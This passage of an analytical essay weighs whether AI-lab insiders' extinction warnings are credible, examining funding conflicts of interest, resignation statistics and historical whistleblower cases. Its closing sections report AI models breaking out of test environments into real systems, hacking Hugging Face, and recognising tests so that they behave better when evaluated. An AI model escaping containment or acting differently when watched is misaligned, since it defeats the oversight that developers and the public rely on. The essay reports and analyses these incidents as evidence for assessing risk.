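The two halt campaigns are then good evidence about the people who run them, who took the donor's money and asked for something that would hurt the donor. But an application for a halt campaign had a 10% chance of success, while other applications had a 50% chance. The public would hear 40 groups describe the danger and propose remedies that the labs could accept, and only two ask the labs to stop. Someone who profits from alarm and would lose from a halt would want roughly this result. Rare funding for halt campaigns could therefore support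 the interest explanation, even though each campaign, taken alone, counts against it.

The donor might have an innocent reason, such as thinking that governments will never agree to a halt. If donors who own no lab shares received similar applications and funded 8 of the 20 halt campaigns, share ownership would look like part of the reason the first donor funded only 2. If they also funded only 2, the low rate would more likely reflect a common opinion about what works. This comparison requires lists of rejected applications, which neither donors nor applicants have much reason to publish. The lists would also miss some cases, because groups that expect a refusal may leave the word "halt" out of their applications.

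The best-known loss of funding in this field came in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, withdrew from several areas of grant-making. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, lost one of its main sources of money. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, blamed Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. Moskovitz replied that the limits on his own time and energy mattered too. People on LessWrong often argue for a halt, but they also argue about many other things, and the dispute was mostly about reputation. The episode is evidence that depending on one rich donor is risky, but much weaker evidence that Moskovitz, who has since called for a slowdown himself, punishes people who want to stop AI.

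Tallinn's support for MIRI is a clear counterexample. But one donor's choices don't show how the rest behave, and most of the money from people inside the labs has gone to milder causes. Amodei's $1 million, for example, went to a super PAC that promotes safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

### The claim that Anthropic's allies are behind the alarm

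On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon resigned, the *Washington Examiner* published an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Crozier reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about the possible harms of AI.

Some of the links between these funders and AI companies are real. Tallinn and Moskovitz have invested in AI companies, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A reader who knew only this would be right to ask how independent the groups are.

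Bass set out the fullest version of the theory three days before Crozier's article. Bass says that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, which funds most of a network that includes the AI evaluator METR and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to work in newsrooms. In Bass's account, as Anthropic grows, the network has more to spend on raising alarm about AI. The alarm advertises Anthropic's models and increases demand for regulation, which helps Anthropic grow. Bass concludes that all of these groups need the company to survive, and that METR, though supposedly independent, is "on Anthropic's payroll".

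The first step is a guess, because the couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit, but we will assume here that it is correct. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists assets of $7.94 billion and expenses of $377 million for 2024. Without the $500 million that Bass thinks the Anthropic shares were worth soon afterwards, the remaining assets would still have covered spending at that rate for nearly 20 years. The foundation may spend more now, and losing the shares would certainly hurt, but Anthropic's failure would not force the foundation's grantees to close.

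The loop also depends on alarm being good for Anthropic, because a donor's lab shares can explain exaggeration only if exaggeration raises their value. If alarm frightens investors or leads to a halt, the network's wealth gives it a reason to play down the danger.

The Tarbell Center had already answered similar complaints. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said in an earlier Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that the center maintained "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". The center's fellows and their newsrooms decide what to publish. NBC had told its readers that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the center. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI had complained about an NBC article, and that the center saw attempts to discredit its journalists as proof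 that those journalists needed its funding.

The journalists' published work is better evidence of their independence than a promise. The Tarbell Center publishes *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised groups on the safety side, including the one that Anthropic helps to fund, for concealing donors, and compared them unfavourably with a super PAC that names all of its own. A mouthpiece for Anthropic's allies would be unlikely to publish that article. But one article can't show that the fellows choose their subjects as they would without the money, and donors who care about AI risk may get the coverage they want just by paying for more reporters on the subject.

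A related report, Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, puts Moskovitz at the centre of a network of "front groups" that includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The total in its title is a misleading measure of spending on AI safety advocacy. According to the *New York Post*'s summary, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the donors had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. About $611 million, roughly a tenth of the amount spent, had gone to political candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations. Moskovitz's philanthropy also funds work on global health and animal welfare.

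The strongest evidence against the theory came in November. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares of MIRI both signed it. The Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them.

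These groups attacked Anthropic's main selling point at a time when front groups for its investors would have had little reason to do so. Their signatures don't prove that every safety group is independent, but they are very hard to reconcile with a network that has to avoid harming Anthropic.

Other signatures deserve less weight. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Both may believe everything they signed, but they could gain if customers trusted Anthropic less.

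*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent people in AI safety who once saw Anthropic as an ally and now see it as a threat. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. They wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

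### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

The sums that critics have argued about so far may be small compared with future donations. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and that portion was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). On those figures, each founder had shares worth about $20 billion and would keep $4 billion. A month earlier, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, had put each stake at about 240 million shares.

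If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year, they would give $5.6 billion annually, about 15 times what Good Ventures spent in 2024. Much of it may go to global health or animal welfare, but even a small part could make the founders the largest donors to the groups that judge Anthropic.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what happens when gifts from an AI company's employees become the main income of the organisations that are supposed to oversee the company. No one has to threaten these organisations to influence them, because a group that wants to double its staff knows that those employees could fund it. Friedman noticed that defence analysts avoid offending even potential sponsors.

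Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, a charity that expects a gift from them has much the same interest in the share price as they do. When Anthropic's market value fell from $1.5 trillion towards $1 trillion, the value of the founders' pledge fell from $112 billion to about $75 billion. A safety group counting on some of that money would have had a financial reason to avoid causing another fall. If warnings lower the share price, this pressure discourages exaggeration and would tend to make groups too polite about the labs.

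Anthropic also matches employees' donations with its own shares. According to an employee who has helped colleagues plan their giving, the company gives three shares for each one that early staff donate, on up to half of their holdings, and one for each that later staff donate, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $10 million and donates half. The charity receives $5 million from her and $15 million from Anthropic, and she keeps $5 million. If the price then falls by 10%, she loses $500,000 and the charity loses $2 million if it has not sold.

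Her pledge halves what she personally stands to lose if the company slows down. But if she cares about the charity's money as much as her own, her stake in Anthropic has risen from $10 million to $25 million. Giving shares away removes a selfish motive to oppose a slowdown, but it can leave a larger unselfish one.

### Joe Carlsmith and the argument over shares

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in late 2025 started a public argument about this kind of conflict. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave.

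As he left, he wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He supported the right kind of worldwide ban on building it until people understood much better how to do so safely. New employees rarely write such things about their employer, but Anthropic's communications staff saw the text before he published it. He could therefore say all this without losing the job, so he risked less by saying it than it first appears.

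He also decided to accept shares for the time being. He admitted that they might bias him, and said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and helping his family. Admitting the ordinary reasons earns him some trust, because he could easily have mentioned only the donations.

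One critic replied that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his shares to charity disagreed. He said he never noticed himself thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and he believed that the opinions of friends and colleagues distorted his judgment far more. Another reader pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them. I doubt either side could settle this by introspection, and the employee accepted that outsiders need not believe him.

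Owning shares in the company should in principle make a person's warning more believable, but another participant in the discussion doubted that this works on the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is good for the company and many already think that talk of extinction helps it. It may work better inside the company, where colleagues who own the same shares know what a delay would cost them and that the person asking for it would lose money too.

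### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the non-profits want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models.

The plaintiffs are asking for as much restraint as any of the halt campaigns, but their suit tests the interest explanation only if one of them depends on money from AI. Public Citizen says that it accepts no money from corporations. That rules out a grant from a lab, but not one from a foundation whose donor owns lab shares. Unless it has such a funder, it would lose no money if the labs stopped. It has criticised large companies for half a century, and it had already used Coxon's resignation to press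 its case in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. By Calvert's reasoning, a government learns little when such a group objects to one more industry.

The suit may matter more for its effect on the labs' own warnings. The plaintiffs cite company leaders who have said that AI could threaten humanity. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, even if they were not against its interest at the time. An executive who saw a frightening interview as free publicity in 2023 has to consider in 2026 that it may help a judge decide against the company.

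## Whether a sincere warning is an accurate one

A judge could accept that AI executives were sincere in their warnings about extinction and still have to decide whether the warnings were accurate. Threat inflation can be sincere when people misjudge a danger. The earlier calculation about motive dealt with what people reveal about themselves when they resign at a personal sacrifice, but their resignations may reveal much less about AI.

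A resignation could still reveal something, because employees who see alarming things at work are presumably more likely to quit. How much outsiders can infer depends on how many people could have quit and how many did.

### How many resignations to expect

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier labs have 5,000 employees and that, if the danger is low, each independently has a 0.1% chance of quitting in alarm anyway. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. So even when the danger is low, there is about a 99.3% chance that at least one employee quits in alarm.

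Suppose the chance rises to 1% per employee if the danger is high. At least one resignation is then practically certain. Someone who learns only that an employee has quit in alarm learns almost nothing about the danger, because a resignation was practically certain whether the danger was high or low.

The number of people who quit is better evidence. We would expect 5 resignations if the danger is low and 50 if it is high, so more than about 20 would point to high danger. If Jacob Coxon had been the only one to leave, his departure would be reassuring on these figures, since a high danger should have led dozens of his colleagues to leave too.

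If each employee decided independently, twenty-five resignations would favour high danger over low by about 280,000 to one. That assumption makes the figure absurdly high, and nobody should be that confident on such evidence.

### Warnings that share a source

Suppose instead that the 5,000 employees belong to 1,000 groups of five friends, and that each group leaves or stays together. Each group has a 0.1% chance of leaving if the danger is low and a 1% chance if it is high. Twenty-five resignations now reflect only five decisions, which favour high danger by about 12 to one. That is still useful evidence, but more than 20,000 times weaker than before.

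Real decisions to speak out are linked in similar ways. Joe Benton said more about leaving Anthropic because Coxon had resigned. The July statement on pacing AI development also made later warnings easier to give. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the statement partly because it showed everyone at the labs that favouring a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved".

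People can also share the reasons for their fear. Goertzel traces the usual argument among effective altruists to two ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that a system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. The other is that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, leads a system to seize resources and remove whatever is in its way. If one of these ideas is wrong, everyone who relied on it has made the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the idea is right.

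Hiring may strengthen the effect. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that a sense of doom "attracts talent" there. He adds that Evan Hubinger, who supported Coxon's warning in September, had been giving similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so. Claude did not exist then, so his fear can't have begun with anything he saw in the unreleased models of 2026. He may have been right early, and models that broke out of their test environments have since done part of what he feared.

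Opinions from outside the labs help only a little here. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan reports. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The survey is good evidence that the worry extended beyond a few companies, but since a change in the question can double the answer, it is poor evidence for any particular number.

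### What the insiders have seen

Even many independent resignations would be informative about the danger only if employees could observe it in their work. If the danger depends on systems that nobody has built, they may be guessing much as outsiders are.

Coxon's critics complained that he had given outsiders nothing to examine. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his post was vague and offered no proof. She wanted screenshots, emails or an example of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and he had not named a project that regulators could stop. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected it to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about what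 they did.

Forlini was gentler than the other two. She thought that giving up his shares counted in Coxon's favour, and that a warning with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak without having to prove a case.

The criticism describes the post fairly, but it treats Coxon as a witness to misconduct. His claim was that the whole enterprise was too dangerous even if everyone followed the rules, and he had said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He may also have had to keep internal documents confidential. These are good reasons for not producing evidence of wrongdoing, but they don't give the public a reason to believe the danger is as large as he says.

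His defenders reply that the warning is about the future. Axios explained that nobody is saying today's AI is an imminent threat of this kind. The fear is that systems will soon improve themselves and become much harder to predict or control, so a leaked email about a current model could not settle the matter. Axios also said it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

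The two parts of this defence conflict, because an insider's view of present systems is less useful the more the danger lies in future ones. Seeing an unreleased model puts an employee some months ahead of the public, which helps in judging how fast the technology is improving. It helps less in judging what goals a much more capable system would have, or whether people could stop it.

Another reply is that senior colleagues confirmed what Coxon had said. They confirmed that the belief is common at the labs, which answers the suspicion that he invented it but doesn't show that the belief is true.

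Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, drew this distinction well. On the night of the resignation, he wrote in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026) that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of thinking inside the two labs. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what his colleagues believed, but denied that working at a lab gave anyone broad expertise in how the world works.

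The prediction of extinction that Marcus objects to has four steps. Developers must build a system far more capable than people, it must come to act against them, they must fail to stop it, and it must then kill everyone. Someone who trains models knows a lot about the first step and something about the second. The last two depend on war, disease, infrastructure and how governments react. Marcus said that Coxon had not explained the final step with any sophistication, and that he had never seen anyone else in Coxon's camp do so.

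This means that Coxon's years in the labs add less authority to the warning of extinction than to the claim that progress is fast. It doesn't make the last steps improbable, because not knowing how a more capable opponent would win is poor evidence that it would lose. A disaster could also be terrible without killing everybody.

The insiders' estimates also vary widely. Coxon told the New York City Council in October that, on the current path, people were more likely than not to lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the same hearing that the chance of an AI takeover was about a third, according to 高's Chinese report, *AI风险吹哨人”作证*. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Some of the variation comes from predicting different events. Still, if evidence inside the labs settled the matter, we might expect people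 who had seen it to give closer estimates.

A 10% risk estimate may not be a measurement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that inside a lab, such a figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Engineers can base the failure rate of an aircraft part on thousands of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, was more careful to state a condition. He expects people to lose control permanently *if* they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, so readers can at least ask whether that condition is likely to hold.

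Coxon did give the council one piece of first-hand evidence. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at his last job, and that people checked it less carefully than before. This falls far short of showing a risk of extinction, but it is specific, and Anthropic's review records could confirm or refute it.

### The biologists who stopped their own work

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University, who led the group, had himself planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He had put off the experiment after other scientists objected. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to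 antibiotics.

This warning went against the signatories' own interests. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had just helped to invent the most important technique in the field and had strong reasons to keep using it. But the signatories asked for coordinated restraint, which limited their own losses, and researchers largely complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. They wanted to keep postponing the riskiest experiments and to do others in sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside.

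Scientists from the National Institutes of Health then tested the fear at a high-security laboratory in Maryland. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. The live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and the feared disaster did not happen. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter, came to think that people had greatly overstated the hazard. Berg later observed that countless experiments had caused no known harm to public health.

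The scientists were sincere, expert and willing to delay their own work, yet the danger turned out to be much smaller than many people had feared. Their sincerity could not make up for the lack of data, which they admitted in the letter by describing their concern as a judgment about potential rather than demonstrated risk. That was accurate in 1974, and a pause of several months to find out more may have been reasonable, since a warning can justify caution even when it overestimates the danger.

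### The shuttle's seals and the tobacco company's files

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. He worried about the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, and he had data to support his concern. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found soot that hot gas had blown past a seal. The company then measured how well the rubber sprang back when a joint opened slightly. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

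In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failed seal could kill a crew. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and other engineers argued against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. Their advice was awkward for their employer, Thiokol, because NASA was a major customer. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

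The evidence that cold was to blame had not been conclusive, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. But the people who disagreed with Boisjoly could examine the same seals and repeat the same tests. At a public hearing after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of the rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water and showed that it was slow to recover its shape.

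Jeffrey Wigand's motives were easier to attack. Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, had fired him as head of research in 1993, so he had an obvious reason to resent it. In 1995 and 1996, despite a confidentiality agreement, he said publicly that the company knew nicotine was addictive and used ammonia compounds to strengthen its effect. The company sued him and circulated a dossier of about 500 pages attacking his character.

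People could find out whether Wigand was right without deciding whether he was a good man. Chemists could study the effect of ammonia on nicotine. Thousands of pages of the company's papers had already leaked, including one from 1963 in which its top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Later lawsuits brought out millions more pages from across the industry.

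So the biologists, whose motives hardly anyone could fault, overestimated a danger, while a dismissed executive with a possible grudge told the truth. The main difference was the evidence. Boisjoly and Wigand made specific claims about things that already existed, and people who distrusted the two men could check them. The biologists were predicting what organisms that hardly anyone had made might do.

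Three cases can't show how often such warnings are right. Boisjoly and Wigand are also famous partly because events or documents proved them right. Engineers who objected to launches that then went well have mostly been forgotten, so a list of celebrated whistleblowers makes whistleblowers look more reliable than they are.

### Which parts of the AI warning others can check

Coxon's prediction of extinction is closer to the biologists' letter than to Boisjoly's memo, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. But some of the evidence behind it, like the soot on the seals, has already been observed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and it found a fourth in September. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that in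 mid-September OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour.

Experts disagree about what these incidents mean. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits called them "generally" security incidents and suggested that better security practices might be more attainable as a first step. He declined to predict the future and accepted that alignment looked harder than his own work. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic itself changed its emphasis. In July it mostly blamed operations, because someone had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In September it stressed that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use that connection.

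If poor isolation was the main cause of the incidents, they should nearly stop once the labs fix the isolation. If the models' own tendencies matter more, models should keep trying to get out of properly sealed environments, and monitors should detect the attempts. Anthropic has hired the evaluator METR to investigate its incidents, so someone outside the company can examine the records. Proof that models persistently try to escape would support one step in Coxon's argument, but it would not establish whether they could succeed against a prepared opponent or whether success would mean extinction.

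*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Such tools would help with the problem that models can now recognise a test, as Coxon told Mills. Neither the biologists nor Boisjoly faced this problem. A rubber seal behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may be falsely reassuring, so evaluators will have to find out how it behaves when it does not recognise one.
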